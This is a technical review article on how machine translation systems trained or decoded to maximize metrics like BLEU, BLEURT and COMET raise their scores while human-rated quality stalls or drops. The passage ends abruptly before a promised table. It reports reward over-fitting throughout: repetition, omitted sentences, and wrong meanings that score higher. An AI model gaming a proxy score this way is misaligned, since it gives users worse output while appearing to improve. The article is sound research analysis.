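# Overoptimization of reference-based metrics in machine translation

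## How translations are scored against references and optimized for the score

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one language into another. To evaluate a system, developers usually run it on sentences that people have already translated and compute a score for how close each output comes to the human translation, called the *reference*. The formula or program that computes the score is the *metric*. Computing a score takes seconds and costs almost nothing, whereas professional translators take days to judge the output and must be paid.

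Because the score is quick to compute, developers can use it to optimize a system as well as to evaluate it. They can train the system to raise the score, or have it generate many candidate translations and output the one that scores best. Both methods have improved translation, but past some point the score can keep rising while quality, as judged by people, stays the same or falls. Raising the score past that point is called *overoptimization*.

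A sentence can have many correct translations, so a translation can't be checked as simply as a sorted list can. The German sentence *Der Ausschuss lehnte den Vorschlag am Freitag ab* can become "The committee rejected the proposal on Friday", "The committee turned down the proposal on Friday" or "On Friday the panel voted the proposal down", and a translator could defend any of them. The reference is whichever one the translator happened to write, and a metric measures how far a system's output is from that one.

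### Counting shared words and characters

BLEU, which dates from 2002, is the best-known metric, and it counts word sequences. For each length *n* from one to four it computes a precision *p*ₙ, the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. (A sequence that occurs once in the reference can account for only one match.) The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, times a penalty for outputs that are too short:

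$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here *c* is the length of the output in words and *r* the length of the reference. Without the brevity penalty BP, a system could get high precision by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference. People usually report BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100.

In this example, the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal on Friday", and scoring ignores capitals and the full stop. The output "The committee turned down the proposal on Friday" has the four precisions 6/8, 4/7, 2/6 and 1/5, giving a BLEU score of 41. "The committee approved the proposal on Friday" has precisions of 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, giving a score of 49. The output with the opposite meaning scores higher because it replaces "rejected" with one word, while the correct paraphrase uses two.

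Developers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such accidents only partly cancel out. In *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023) scored a second professional translation of an English–German test set against the first. The second translation got 31.5 BLEU and their ordinary neural system got 37.1 on the same sentences, although professional raters gave the human translation less than half the system's error score.

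The metric chrF works on characters instead of words. It combines a precision *P*, the share of the output's character sequences that occur in the reference, with a recall *R*, the share of the reference's character sequences that occur in the output. Both are averages over sequences of one to six characters:

$$\text{chrF}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \text{and with } \beta=2:\quad \text{chrF} = \frac{5\,P\,R}{4P+R}$$

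The parameter β sets how many times more recall counts than precision. With β = 2, a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8 give a chrF of 0.75. Swapping the two values lowers it to 0.63. Omitting text that is in the reference therefore lowers the score more than adding text that is not, which affects the length of outputs.

Popović (2015), in *CHRF*, proposed chrF with β set to 1 or 3, and chose the 3 more or less arbitrarily. Popović (2016), in *CHRF deconstructed*, tested eleven values from 1/6 to 6 against human rankings from WMT, the yearly machine translation conference whose competitions supply much of the field's human judgment. A β of 2 agreed best with the rankings, but its average correlation was only slightly higher than with equal weights (0.370 against 0.365). Matching characters helps with heavily inflected languages, because a word with a different ending still matches on most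 of its letters. In a small English–Serbian sample, the scores of sentences that people had rated perfect had a standard deviation of 25.0 under a word-based F-score and 7.7 under chrF.

### Metrics that learn from human ratings

Both counts ignore meaning. A *learned metric* is a neural network that developers train to predict the rating a person would give. BLEURT, for instance, takes two inputs, the reference and the output. To build it, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, started from BERT, a Google language model that had already learned from large amounts of text. They then made about 6.5 million damaged or reworded copies of Wikipedia sentences, by dropping words, by having BERT fill in gaps, and by translating sentences into another language and back. The network practised on these pairs by predicting, among other things, their BLEU scores and whether one sentence implied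 the other. Only after that did it learn from human ratings, by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the rating:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\text{rating}_i - f(\text{reference}_i,\text{output}_i)\right)^2$$

The invented pairs are there because ratings are scarce. For the tests on 2017 data the training set held 5,360 of them.

COMET adds the source sentence as a third input. In *COMET* (2020), Rei, Stewart and colleagues pass the source, the output and the reference separately through a multilingual language model, which turns each into a vector. They compute the element-by-element product and absolute difference of the output's vector with each of the other two, and feed the results, along with the output and reference vectors, to a small network that predicts the rating. Training again minimizes squared error. What the score means depends on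 the ratings used in training. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), from the company that developed COMET, describes three versions. One learned from Direct Assessment, in which raters place a translation on a continuous scale, another from the amount of editing a translator needed to repair the output, and the third from marked and weighted errors.

Learned metrics agree with human raters better than count-based metrics do. In one test on English–German output from 2019, Rei and colleagues used pairs of translations that raters had separated by more than 25 points. BLEU put about 62 percent of the pairs in the raters' order (rank correlation 0.248), chrF 66 percent (0.321), and the best COMET version 71 percent (0.427). This gain has changed practice. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, switches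 its main metric from BLEU to COMET partway through. But COMET still misordered more than a quarter of the pairs, even though each had a clear winner and nobody had tuned any of the systems to raise its COMET score.

A *reference-free metric*, also known as quality estimation or QE, predicts the rating from the source and the output alone. It can therefore score translations of sentences that no person has translated, which makes it convenient for optimization on large amounts of text. However, it does not compare the output with anything a person wrote in the target language.

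### Training a system on the metric

A neural translation model with parameters θ gives every possible output *y* for a source sentence *x* a probability *p*_θ(*y*|*x*), which it builds up word by word. In ordinary training, developers adjust θ so that the reference translations become more probable. The metric plays no part in this. To bring it in, they treat the model as a *policy*, something that chooses outputs and earns a reward for each, and they maximize the expected reward. For one source sentence with reference *y*\*:

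$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\,r(y,y^*)\,\right] = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y|x)\; r(y,y^*)$$

The reward *r* is the metric. BLEU counts whole words and so has no useful derivative, but none is necessary, because θ enters the sum only through the probabilities. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\,r(y,y^*)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)\,\right] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-b)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_k|x)$$

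There are too many possible translations to sum over, so the right-hand side is estimated from a sample. The model produces *K* translations, the metric scores each one, and the update makes those that score above the baseline *b* more probable and those that score below it less probable. Subtracting *b* reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value, as long as *b* does not depend on the translation it is compared with.

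If the baseline *b* is an average over all sentences, every translation of a hard sentence looks bad, including the best one available. *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (Donato, Yu and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares each translation only with others of the same source, subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. (GRPO, a method for training language models, uses the same kind of comparison.) With sentence-level BLEU as the reward and some further changes to the weighting, the average over nine translation tasks rose from 25.9 to 27.8 BLEU. The older method, with a running average as its baseline, stayed at 25.8. These scores are for *greedy decoding*, in which the system takes the most probable next word at every step. They are good evidence that the optimization works, but weak evidence that a reader would prefer the translations,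 because BLEU was both the reward and the evaluation metric.

*Minimum risk training*, or MRT, pursues the same goal over a fixed set of candidates. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought it to neural systems. For each source sentence they draw up to 100 translations from the model, add the reference, and remove duplicates. Within this set *S* they rescale the probabilities and minimize the expected loss, or *risk*, where the loss Δ is the metric with a minus sign:

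$$\tilde R(\theta) = \sum_{y\in S} Q(y)\,\Delta(y,y^*), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y|x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_\theta(y'|x)^\alpha}$$

Their own example has three candidates with losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Moving probability to the best candidate, so that the three have 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, lowers the risk to −0.83. The gradient has a familiar form:

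$$\nabla\tilde R = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\left(\Delta(y,y^*)-\mathbb{E}_Q[\Delta]\right)\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Training makes a candidate more probable when its loss is below the set's average, which serves as the baseline. The exponent α controls how strongly *Q* favours candidates to which the model already assigns high probability. Shen and colleagues found that a value of 0.005 worked well, while 0.1 made BLEU fall dramatically.

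MRT raised BLEU by as much as 7.2 points over ordinary training on Chinese–English test sets, and by about 1.5 points on English–French and English–German. Shen and colleagues suspect that the difference is partly because the Chinese–English sets have four references per sentence and the others have one. They also ran a human evaluation, which many later papers skipped. Two evaluators compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced which. One preferred the MRT version in 54 percent of cases and the ordinary one in 22 percent, and the other did so in 53 and 25 percent. The human judgments therefore agreed with the BLEU gains, at least from this starting point and on this language pair.

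Training on TER worked less well in the same experiments. TER counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference, so lower is better. Training on a sentence-level version of it improved TER from 60.85 to 53.83 on the validation set, but BLEU stayed at about 30 and NIST, a metric related to BLEU, worsened from 8.26 to 6.02. Training on BLEU improved all three metrics and gave a slightly better TER than training on TER did.

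### Choosing among candidates with the metric

The metric can also be used after training. A trained model produces probabilities, and a decoding rule turns them into one translation. The simplest rule is greedy decoding. The usual one is *beam search*, which keeps a handful of partial translations, extends each by a word, keeps the most probable handful, and repeats until the translations are complete. Both are ways of searching for the most probable translation.

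That is a doubtful thing to look for, as Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue. Their English–German models spread probability so thinly over news sentences that a thousand samples per sentence together covered less than a tenth of it. No single translation stands for much of what such a model has learned, and earlier work had found that the most probable output is often an empty string. They recommend *minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding, an older idea from speech recognition and translation. Given a set of candidates *H* and *N* translations *y*₁ … *y*_N sampled from the model, it outputs the candidate with the highest average score against the samples:

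$$y^{\text{MBR}} = \underset{h\in H}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}u(h,y_n)$$

The function *u* is the *utility metric*, which can be any metric that compares an output with a reference. The samples are *pseudo-references*, system outputs that stand in for human translations. Usually the same samples also serve as candidates. Eikema and Aziz point out that searching for the most probable translation is a special case. Its utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, which would be a poor way to evaluate translations.

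Suppose the model draws three sample translations of the German sentence about the committee. They differ only in the middle: "rejected the proposal", "rejected the plan" and "approved the proposal". With BLEU as the utility metric, the scores are as follows.

| Candidate | Against "rejected the proposal" | Against "rejected the plan" | Against "approved the proposal" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
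| The committee rejected the proposal on Friday | 100 | 49 | 49 | 66 |
| The committee rejected the plan on Friday | 49 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| The committee approved the proposal on Friday | 49 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The zeros appear because those two sentences share no three-word sequence. Practical versions of sentence-level BLEU use smoothing to avoid such zeros. The first candidate wins because it is the closest to all the others, and it happens to be right. If the model draws "approved the plan" instead of "rejected the plan", the pattern of scores is the same, but "approved the proposal" is now the closest to the others. It wins with a score of 66, and the system reports that the committee approved the proposal.

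The procedure thus replaces the human reference with several samples from the model itself. Freitag and colleagues explain that one would ideally average over the translations people might write, but that distribution is unknown, so the procedure uses the model's distribution instead. This is reasonable when the model is good, but a translation with an error that appears in most of the samples gets a high score because it matches them.

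It also takes a lot of computation. Using *N* samples in both roles requires *N*² comparisons, so the 1,024 samples per sentence that Freitag and colleagues used require over a million. More samples do seem to help. In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) went from 30 samples to 405 with the metric BEER as the utility, and also reported BLEU to check for overfitting to BEER. Both scores rose, which is some evidence against overfitting, but the two metrics could share a flaw that this comparison would not reveal.

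A *blind spot* is a kind of translation error that a metric penalizes too little or not at all. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) give two reasons why MBR decoding may run into blind spots. Random samples contain mistakes that are rare in beam search output, which learned metrics are mostly trained on. These metrics were also not trained or designed to compare an output with a pseudo-reference. Amrhein and Sennrich add that a field can gradually move toward models that make such errors without optimizing a metric directly, if researchers keep choosing between model designs by their metric scores.

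### When the score and the quality come apart

People have to read the translations to check whether a higher metric score means a better translation. The most careful method in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error with its type and severity. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, a major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment's score is the sum of its points, averaged over raters, and lower is better.

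Their English–German results show how much metric scores and human readers' judgments of the same outputs can differ. All the MBR rows below use BLEURT as the utility metric and differ only in how candidates were sampled. Epsilon sampling excludes any word with a model probability under 0.02. Nucleus sampling picks from the most probable words that together make up 90 percent of the probability. A higher temperature makes the candidates more varied.

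| Output | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 76.1 | 59.0 | 0.55 |
| Beam search | 37.1 | 74.4 | 58.0 | 1.36 |
| MBR, epsilon sampling, temperature 1 | 34.7 | 78.6 | 61.9 | 1.04 |
| MBR, nucleus sampling, temperature 1.5 | 31.9 | 78.9 | 60.8 | 1.25 |
| MBR, epsilon sampling, temperature 2 | 27.5 | 79.6 | 60.0 | 1.26 |

Three outcomes are possible when developers push a metric up, and this one table contains all of them.

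*Quality improves, but less than the score suggests.* Going from beam search to MBR with epsilon sampling at temperature 1 raises BLEURT by 4.2 points and cuts the human raters' error score by about a quarter. The system's BLEURT score is now 2.5 points above the human translator's, but its error score is still nearly twice the translator's. *Metric bias* is the tendency of a metric to overrate outputs that were selected using it or a related metric.

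Moving from nucleus sampling to epsilon sampling at temperature 2 raises BLEURT by 0.7 points without improving quality. The error score goes from 1.25 to 1.26.

The metric score can rise while translation quality falls. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 with epsilon sampling adds one point of BLEURT but makes the error score about a fifth worse. Freitag and colleagues call this "reward over-fitting".

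The apparent outcome depends on the baseline. The temperature-2 output is the worst of the three MBR versions here but still beats beam search, so a paper that reported only those two rows could fairly claim an improvement.

Other metrics do not reliably show which outcome has occurred. BLEU falls when the temperature goes up and the translations get worse (from 34.7 to 27.5), but also when MBR replaces beam search and they get better (from 37.1 to 34.7). COMET ranks the four machine outputs in the same order as the raters do, but places three of them above the human translation.

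Only gross failures are obvious without human raters. For example, *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used minimum risk training to optimize an English–German system for BLEURT. The system's BLEURT score rose by 15 percent, while its BLEU score fell to zero.

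## Google's 2016 translation system: training on BLEU

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the neural system Google was building to replace its older, phrase-based one. When the researchers trained the system to raise its BLEU score, the score rose but human raters saw no improvement. The system belongs to a past generation. It was a recurrent network with eight layers to process the source sentence and eight to generate the translation.

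### Refining a converged model

Training had two stages. The first used ordinary likelihood training, which makes the reference translations more probable, until the model stopped improving. For English–French, with 36 million sentence pairs, this took about six days on 96 graphics processors. The second stage maximized the expected reward and took about three more days.

The reward was not quite BLEU. BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, and without smoothing a single sentence easily scores zero, as "The committee rejected the plan on Friday" does against "The committee approved the proposal on Friday". Wu and colleagues used a substitute, GLEU, which pools the sequences of one to four words before dividing:

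$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{\text{matching sequences}}{\text{sequences in the output}},\; \frac{\text{matching sequences}}{\text{sequences in the reference}}\right)$$

The first fraction is precision and the second is recall. The two committee sentences have 22 sequences each and share seven, so their GLEU is 0.32. Taking the minimum also penalizes short outputs, as BLEU's brevity penalty does. If a seven-word reference begins with "The committee", the output "The committee" has perfect precision but a recall of 3/22, so its GLEU is 0.14. An output that is too long scores lower because its precision falls.

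Wu and colleagues found that GLEU correlates well with BLEU over a whole corpus. Like BLEU, GLEU does not measure whether a translation preserves the meaning of the reference. If the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal on Friday", replacing "rejected" with "approved" gives a score of 0.59, while the correct paraphrase "turned down" gives 0.50.

For the baseline, they drew 15 translations of each source sentence from the model and subtracted their mean reward. To keep training stable they also retained some of the first-stage objective:

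$$O_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\, O_{\text{likelihood}} + O_{\text{reward}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.017$$

The likelihood term still matters at a weight of 0.017 because it is on a larger scale than GLEU. GLEU lies between 0 and 1, whereas the likelihood term is a sum of log-probabilities over the whole sentence. On English–French development data, the first-stage model's log-probability averaged about −1.46 per token, or about −36 for a translation of 25 tokens. Multiplying that by 0.017 gives −0.6, which is about the same magnitude as a typical reward.

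Refinement continued until BLEU on the development set stopped rising, so BLEU decided when to stop as well as (through GLEU) what to reward.

### Higher BLEU, unchanged ratings

The single-model scores below are averages over eight training runs. An ensemble combines the predictions of eight models.

| System | BLEU before refinement | BLEU after | Human rating before | Human rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
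| English–French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 | | |
| English–German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 | | |
| English–French, ensemble | 40.35 | 41.16 | 4.46 | 4.44 |
| English–German, ensemble | 26.20 | 26.30 | | |

English–French gained almost one BLEU point. English–German gained about 0.4 on the development set but lost 0.07 on the test set, so even its BLEU improvement did not carry over to new sentences.

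Part of the French gain could also be achieved with less computation by correcting beam search, which tends to favour short translations. Wu and colleagues had added two corrections, one for length and one that rewards covering every source word. On the development set, these raised the unrefined model from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU, but the refined model only from 32.0 to 32.2. Refinement therefore added 1.7 points with plain beam search and 0.8 with the corrected version. According to Wu and colleagues, the corrections helped the refined model less because the reward had already trained it not to leave out or add material.

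Human raters fluent in both languages compared four French translations side by side for each of 500 English sentences and scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The older phrase-based system averaged 3.87 and the human reference 4.82. The neural ensemble averaged 4.46 before refinement and 4.44 after it.

Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain (0.81 after ensembling) may have been too small for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match translation quality as people perceive it. They did not settle on one, but because of the doubt they left the refinement stage out of their experiments on Google's much larger production data, which covered six translation directions. Those likelihood-trained models still closed between 58 and 87 percent of the gap in ratings between the phrase-based system and human translators.

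### What 500 ratings can show

A drop of 0.02 on a seven-point scale is no evidence of harm. Whether it is evidence against a benefit depends on the study's *power*, the probability that a test detects a real effect, which by convention should be at least 80 percent. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that the most typical design for human rating studies in language processing has too little power to detect small differences between models. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) raises the same problem for claims that a system has tied with human translators, since a small study will often miss a real difference and so produce a tie.

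In the same table of results, the unrefined neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based one and its rating was 0.59 higher, a gain of about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, the 0.81-point BLEU gain from refinement should have added 0.14 to the rating. The rate is rough, because phrase-based and neural systems make different kinds of mistakes.

Wu and colleagues published no error bars, so the rest of the calculation depends on an assumed value of *s*, the standard deviation across sentences of the difference between the two systems' ratings. The average difference over 500 sentences then has a standard error of *s*/√500. Two plausible values of *s* give the following results.

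| Assumed *s* | 95% interval for the true change in rating | Power to detect a gain of 0.14 | Power to detect a gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.11 to +0.07 | 89% | 20% |
| 1.5 | −0.15 to +0.11 | 57% | 11% |

With either assumed standard deviation, the ratings are evidence against a gain as large as 0.14, but they provide very little evidence for or against a gain or loss of 0.05. To detect a change that small with 80 percent power, Google would have needed about 3,100 sentences with the smaller standard deviation and about 7,100 with the larger.

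The first two of the three explanations therefore combine into one, that the study was too small to detect the effect a small BLEU gain might have. It could still have detected a large effect. Shen and colleagues needed only 100 sentence pairs because their evaluators favored the BLEU-trained system by such a wide margin, but their starting model was weaker and their BLEU gains were much larger.

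Individual ratings were noisy too. One source sentence mentioned a dog walker trapped in a quarry. The neural system mistranslated "dog walker" as "dog sled", and its translation got a 2. The phrase-based system's translation got a 6, the top score, even though it had grammatical mistakes and changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues included the example to show that they disagreed with their raters.

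### Whether the reward changes the model

Other researchers continued this kind of training after Google's result. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) reported competitive results on large English–German and Chinese–English tasks but noted that the method is unstable. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic challenge in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, asking whether the BLEU gains came from the reward at all.

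Their test was to replace the reward with a constant, so that every sampled translation earned 1, good or bad. In theory the model should then learn nothing, because the average update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\,1\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)\,\right] = \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y|x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Training a German–English system with a BLEU reward raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, and training it with the constant reward raised the score to 30.72.

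Choshen and colleagues attribute this to what they call the *peakiness effect*. Suppose the model gives its most likely next word a probability of 0.9. Nine times out of ten, it samples that word, and the update raises the word's raw score by an amount proportional to 0.1. The tenth time, it samples another word, and the top word's score drops by an amount proportional to 0.9. Over many draws, these changes cancel. But the same partial sentence rarely comes up more than a few times in training, so in most contexts the model never samples another word and the top word's score only rises. The distribution becomes more peaked whatever the reward is, and earlier work on language generation had found that this alone can improve scores.

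The same reasoning implies that a model will seldom learn to choose a good word that starts with a low probability. In simulations with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, Choshen and colleagues gave the best word a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely words 1 and the rest 0. The best word became the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, it barely moved in a million steps. In their real system, when the reference word was not the one the model rated most likely, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

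They also proved that minimum risk training, in its usual form, does not maximize the expected reward. Their counterexample has three outputs with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 and probabilities that depend on a single parameter. The expected reward peaks when the parameter is 0.25, but training with samples of two outputs converges to about 0.295. The expected reward there is only slightly lower (0.5605 against 0.5625), but they note that a different parameterization can move the two points arbitrarily far apart. The proof does not apply to Google's method, which maximized the expected reward directly.

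Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test in two settings, both using German–English transcripts of talks for the reward stage. The model had already been trained on those talks in the first setting, but only on WMT data in the second, so it had to adapt to a new domain.

| Second-stage training | BLEU, model already trained on the talks | BLEU, model new to the talks |
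|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Ordinary training on the references | | 29.38 |

The constant reward produced no improvement in either setting. In the new domain, it made the model more peaked than any other method did, more than doubling the average probability of the most likely word, but BLEU did not change. This is strong evidence against peakiness as the general explanation. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also moved more correct words out of the lowest ranks by sampling at a higher temperature. They found that subtracting an average reward helped, whereas centring the reward on zero had stopped learning altogether in Choshen and colleagues' experiments.

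The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. On familiar data, even the best method gained only about half a point, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer think a constant reward may have looked as good as a real one because there was little left to learn. Anyone who has references for the new domain will get better results by training on them in the ordinary way (last row of the table). Rewards are useful when someone can score translations but there are no references.

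Donato and colleagues provide further evidence that the choice of reward matters. They trained a German–English system separately on each of several rewards. Training on chrF gave the highest chrF score and training on TER gave the best TER score, while training on BLEURT raised BLEURT the most and lowered BLEU. If training only sharpened the model's output distribution in a general way, the results would not depend on the metric like this. The differences among the count-based metrics were small, though, and the system trained on BLEU scored slightly lower on BLEU than the one trained on TER.

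Google's refinement resembles the first setting in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's table, since Google trained a converged model further on the same task. Both sides of the dispute would expect modest gains there. The beam search finding is also consistent with both sides. Wu and colleagues thought refinement had taught their model to cover the whole source sentence, but Donato and colleagues saw a similar drop in sensitivity to length settings and connected it with more peaked distributions.

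Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, later attributed part of the problem to vocabulary size, because a model must sample a word to learn its reward. When they cut the target vocabulary to 1,000 tokens, the average gain from training on BLEU over four language pairs rose from 0.3 to 1.2 points. But in all four pairs, the small-vocabulary system still scored lower after training on BLEU than the large-vocabulary system did without it.

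None of the experiments on constant rewards included human ratings, so they test whether a BLEU reward raises BLEU but don't show whether readers benefit. Yehudai and colleagues did collect human ratings for another method, which borrows word representations from BERT, but they compared two reward-trained systems and did not include a system trained on likelihood alone.

### Semantic similarity as the reward

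In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) compared three ways of training systems to translate Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English: likelihood alone, minimum risk training on BLEU, and minimum risk training on their own metric, SIMILE. To compute SIMILE, they average learned vectors for the word pieces in the output, do the same for the reference, and take the cosine between the two averages. The word-piece vectors come from training on 16.8 million pairs of paraphrases.

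SIMILE was meant to give credit for meaning when the wording differs. For the reference "All that stuff sure does take a toll", the BLEU-trained system produced "None of this takes a toll", which gets 26 BLEU. The SIMILE-trained system produced "All of this is certain to take its toll", which gets only 19. Their similarity scores, 55 and 77, correctly rank the second translation higher. SIMILE also distinguishes between candidates more often. Among eight translations of the same sentence, 99 percent of pairs had different scores under SIMILE, compared with 85 percent under BLEU, so training had more score differences to learn from.

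Translators rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well the output conveyed the information in the reference.

| Source language | BLEU: likelihood | BLEU: trained on BLEU | BLEU: trained on SIMILE | Rating: likelihood | Rating: trained on BLEU | Rating: trained on SIMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.38 | 17.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 27.52 | 27.92 | 28.56 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
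| Russian | 17.92 | 17.97 | 18.44 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.10 | 15.47 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Training on BLEU raised BLEU in all four languages and lowered the human rating in three, though none of those drops is statistically significant. Averaged over the languages, the rating fell by 0.03, which is close to what Google had seen with a far stronger system. These systems were weak, on a scale where a rating of 1 means the topic is right but the meaning is different.

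Training on SIMILE gave higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU did, in every language. The human ratings are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. Wieting and colleagues describe significant improvements in all languages but one, but that holds mainly against the BLEU-trained systems, and for Czech only at *p* = 0.06. Compared with likelihood training, SIMILE was significantly better only for Russian. In Turkish, the SIMILE-trained system was significantly worse than both of the others. SIMILE and likelihood training have the same average rating over the four languages, 1.03.

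The Turkish failure came from repetition. An average of word vectors changes little when a sentence repeats content, and in early experiments with similarity alone, the models learned to produce long outputs full of repeated words. Wieting and colleagues added a penalty for any difference in length from the reference, which was enough for three of the four languages. In Turkish, where the starting model had the lowest BLEU score, the repetition persisted while both BLEU and the similarity score rose.

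## Translation length under BLEU and chrF

Wieting and colleagues found that their similarity reward led to outputs that were too long. They first tried penalising only outputs longer than the reference, but this favoured short ones.

Every metric that counts matches with a reference translation penalizes both missing and extra words. Penalizing one slightly more than the other does little harm in ordinary evaluation, since most systems produce translations of roughly the right length. But optimizing a system for the metric pushes its translations toward being too short or too long, whichever the metric penalizes less.

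### A length penalty for the whole test set

BLEU's brevity penalty compares the total length of all outputs with the total length of the references. Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues showed in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (2008) that this makes the penalty a poor substitute for recall, because a long translation of one sentence can make up for a short translation of another.

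One of their cases was an Arabic–English system for newswire and weblogs. Tuning it separately for each genre, instead of once on a mixture, raised BLEU from 47.9 to 51.1 on newswire and from 16.3 to 16.8 on weblogs, but lowered it from 31.5 to 30.4 on the two genres combined. The system tuned on the mixture made its newswire translations 14 percent too long and its weblog translations 13 percent too short, so more of its output was in the genre where words were likely to match the reference.

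Chiang and colleagues also let a system delete whole source sentences and tuned it for BLEU. It deleted 8.6 percent of the words in the test set, but its score fell only from 39.3 to 39.1, which is not a significant drop. When the system could delete single words, BLEU rose to 40.1. Some of that gain may reflect better translation, since certain Chinese particles have no English counterpart, but they had no human ratings to check this. The translation of one headline, about urban construction attracting foreign investment in Qinghai, left out both the construction and Qinghai.

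Their remedy was to count each output's length only up to the length of its own reference:

$$\frac{\sum_i \min(c_i, r_i)}{\sum_i r_i} \quad\text{in place of}\quad \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Under this stricter penalty, extra words in one sentence no longer offset missing words in another. With this penalty, the sentence-deleting system scored 2.4 points below the ordinary one, and after retuning it deleted almost nothing.

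### Tuning on one sentence at a time

A different length problem appears when developers apply BLEU to single sentences. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) studied it in phrase-based systems in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*. These systems rank each candidate translation by a weighted sum of several scores, including the probability of the English and the number of words, and tuning sets the weights.

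They tuned the system with pairwise ranking optimization (PRO). The system translates the tuning set with its current weights and keeps up to 1,000 candidates per sentence. For each sentence, PRO draws 5,000 random pairs of candidates, drops those whose metric scores differ by 0.05 or less, and keeps the 50 pairs with the largest differences. A classifier then learns weights that rank the better candidate of each pair higher. The process repeats with the new weights for up to 25 rounds.

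The metric in this loop was BLEU+1, which avoids zeros by adding one to the number of matches and to the number of sequences in the output:

$$p_n = \frac{\text{matching sequences}+1}{\text{sequences in the output}+1}$$

Adding one to both the match count and the total n-gram count raises the precision of a short output more than that of a long output with the same initial precision. Two matches out of four go from 0.50 to 0.60, while four out of eight go only to 0.56. This smoothing leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. Nakov and colleagues argue that an extra match implies an extra word in the reference, so the reference length in the penalty should also increase by one.

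For example, if the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal on Friday", a translation that replaces "rejected" with "turned down" has the same number of matching word sequences of each length as one that omits the verb.

| Output | BLEU | BLEU+1 | BLEU+1, reference length plus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee turned down the proposal on Friday | 41.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| The committee the proposal on Friday | 51.2 | 59.9 | 50.7 |

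Leaving out the verb removes two unmatched words, and the penalty for being one word short is too small to offset the gain. Using the longer reference length just reverses the ranking. But unsmoothed BLEU also scores the broken sentence higher, so smoothing can't be the whole explanation.

The Arabic–English experiments support the same conclusion. In the table below, each cell gives the length of the output relative to the reference on the tuning set, followed by the change in BLEU on the test set. The TED talks, with only one reference per sentence, left more room for improvement than the NIST data, which has four.

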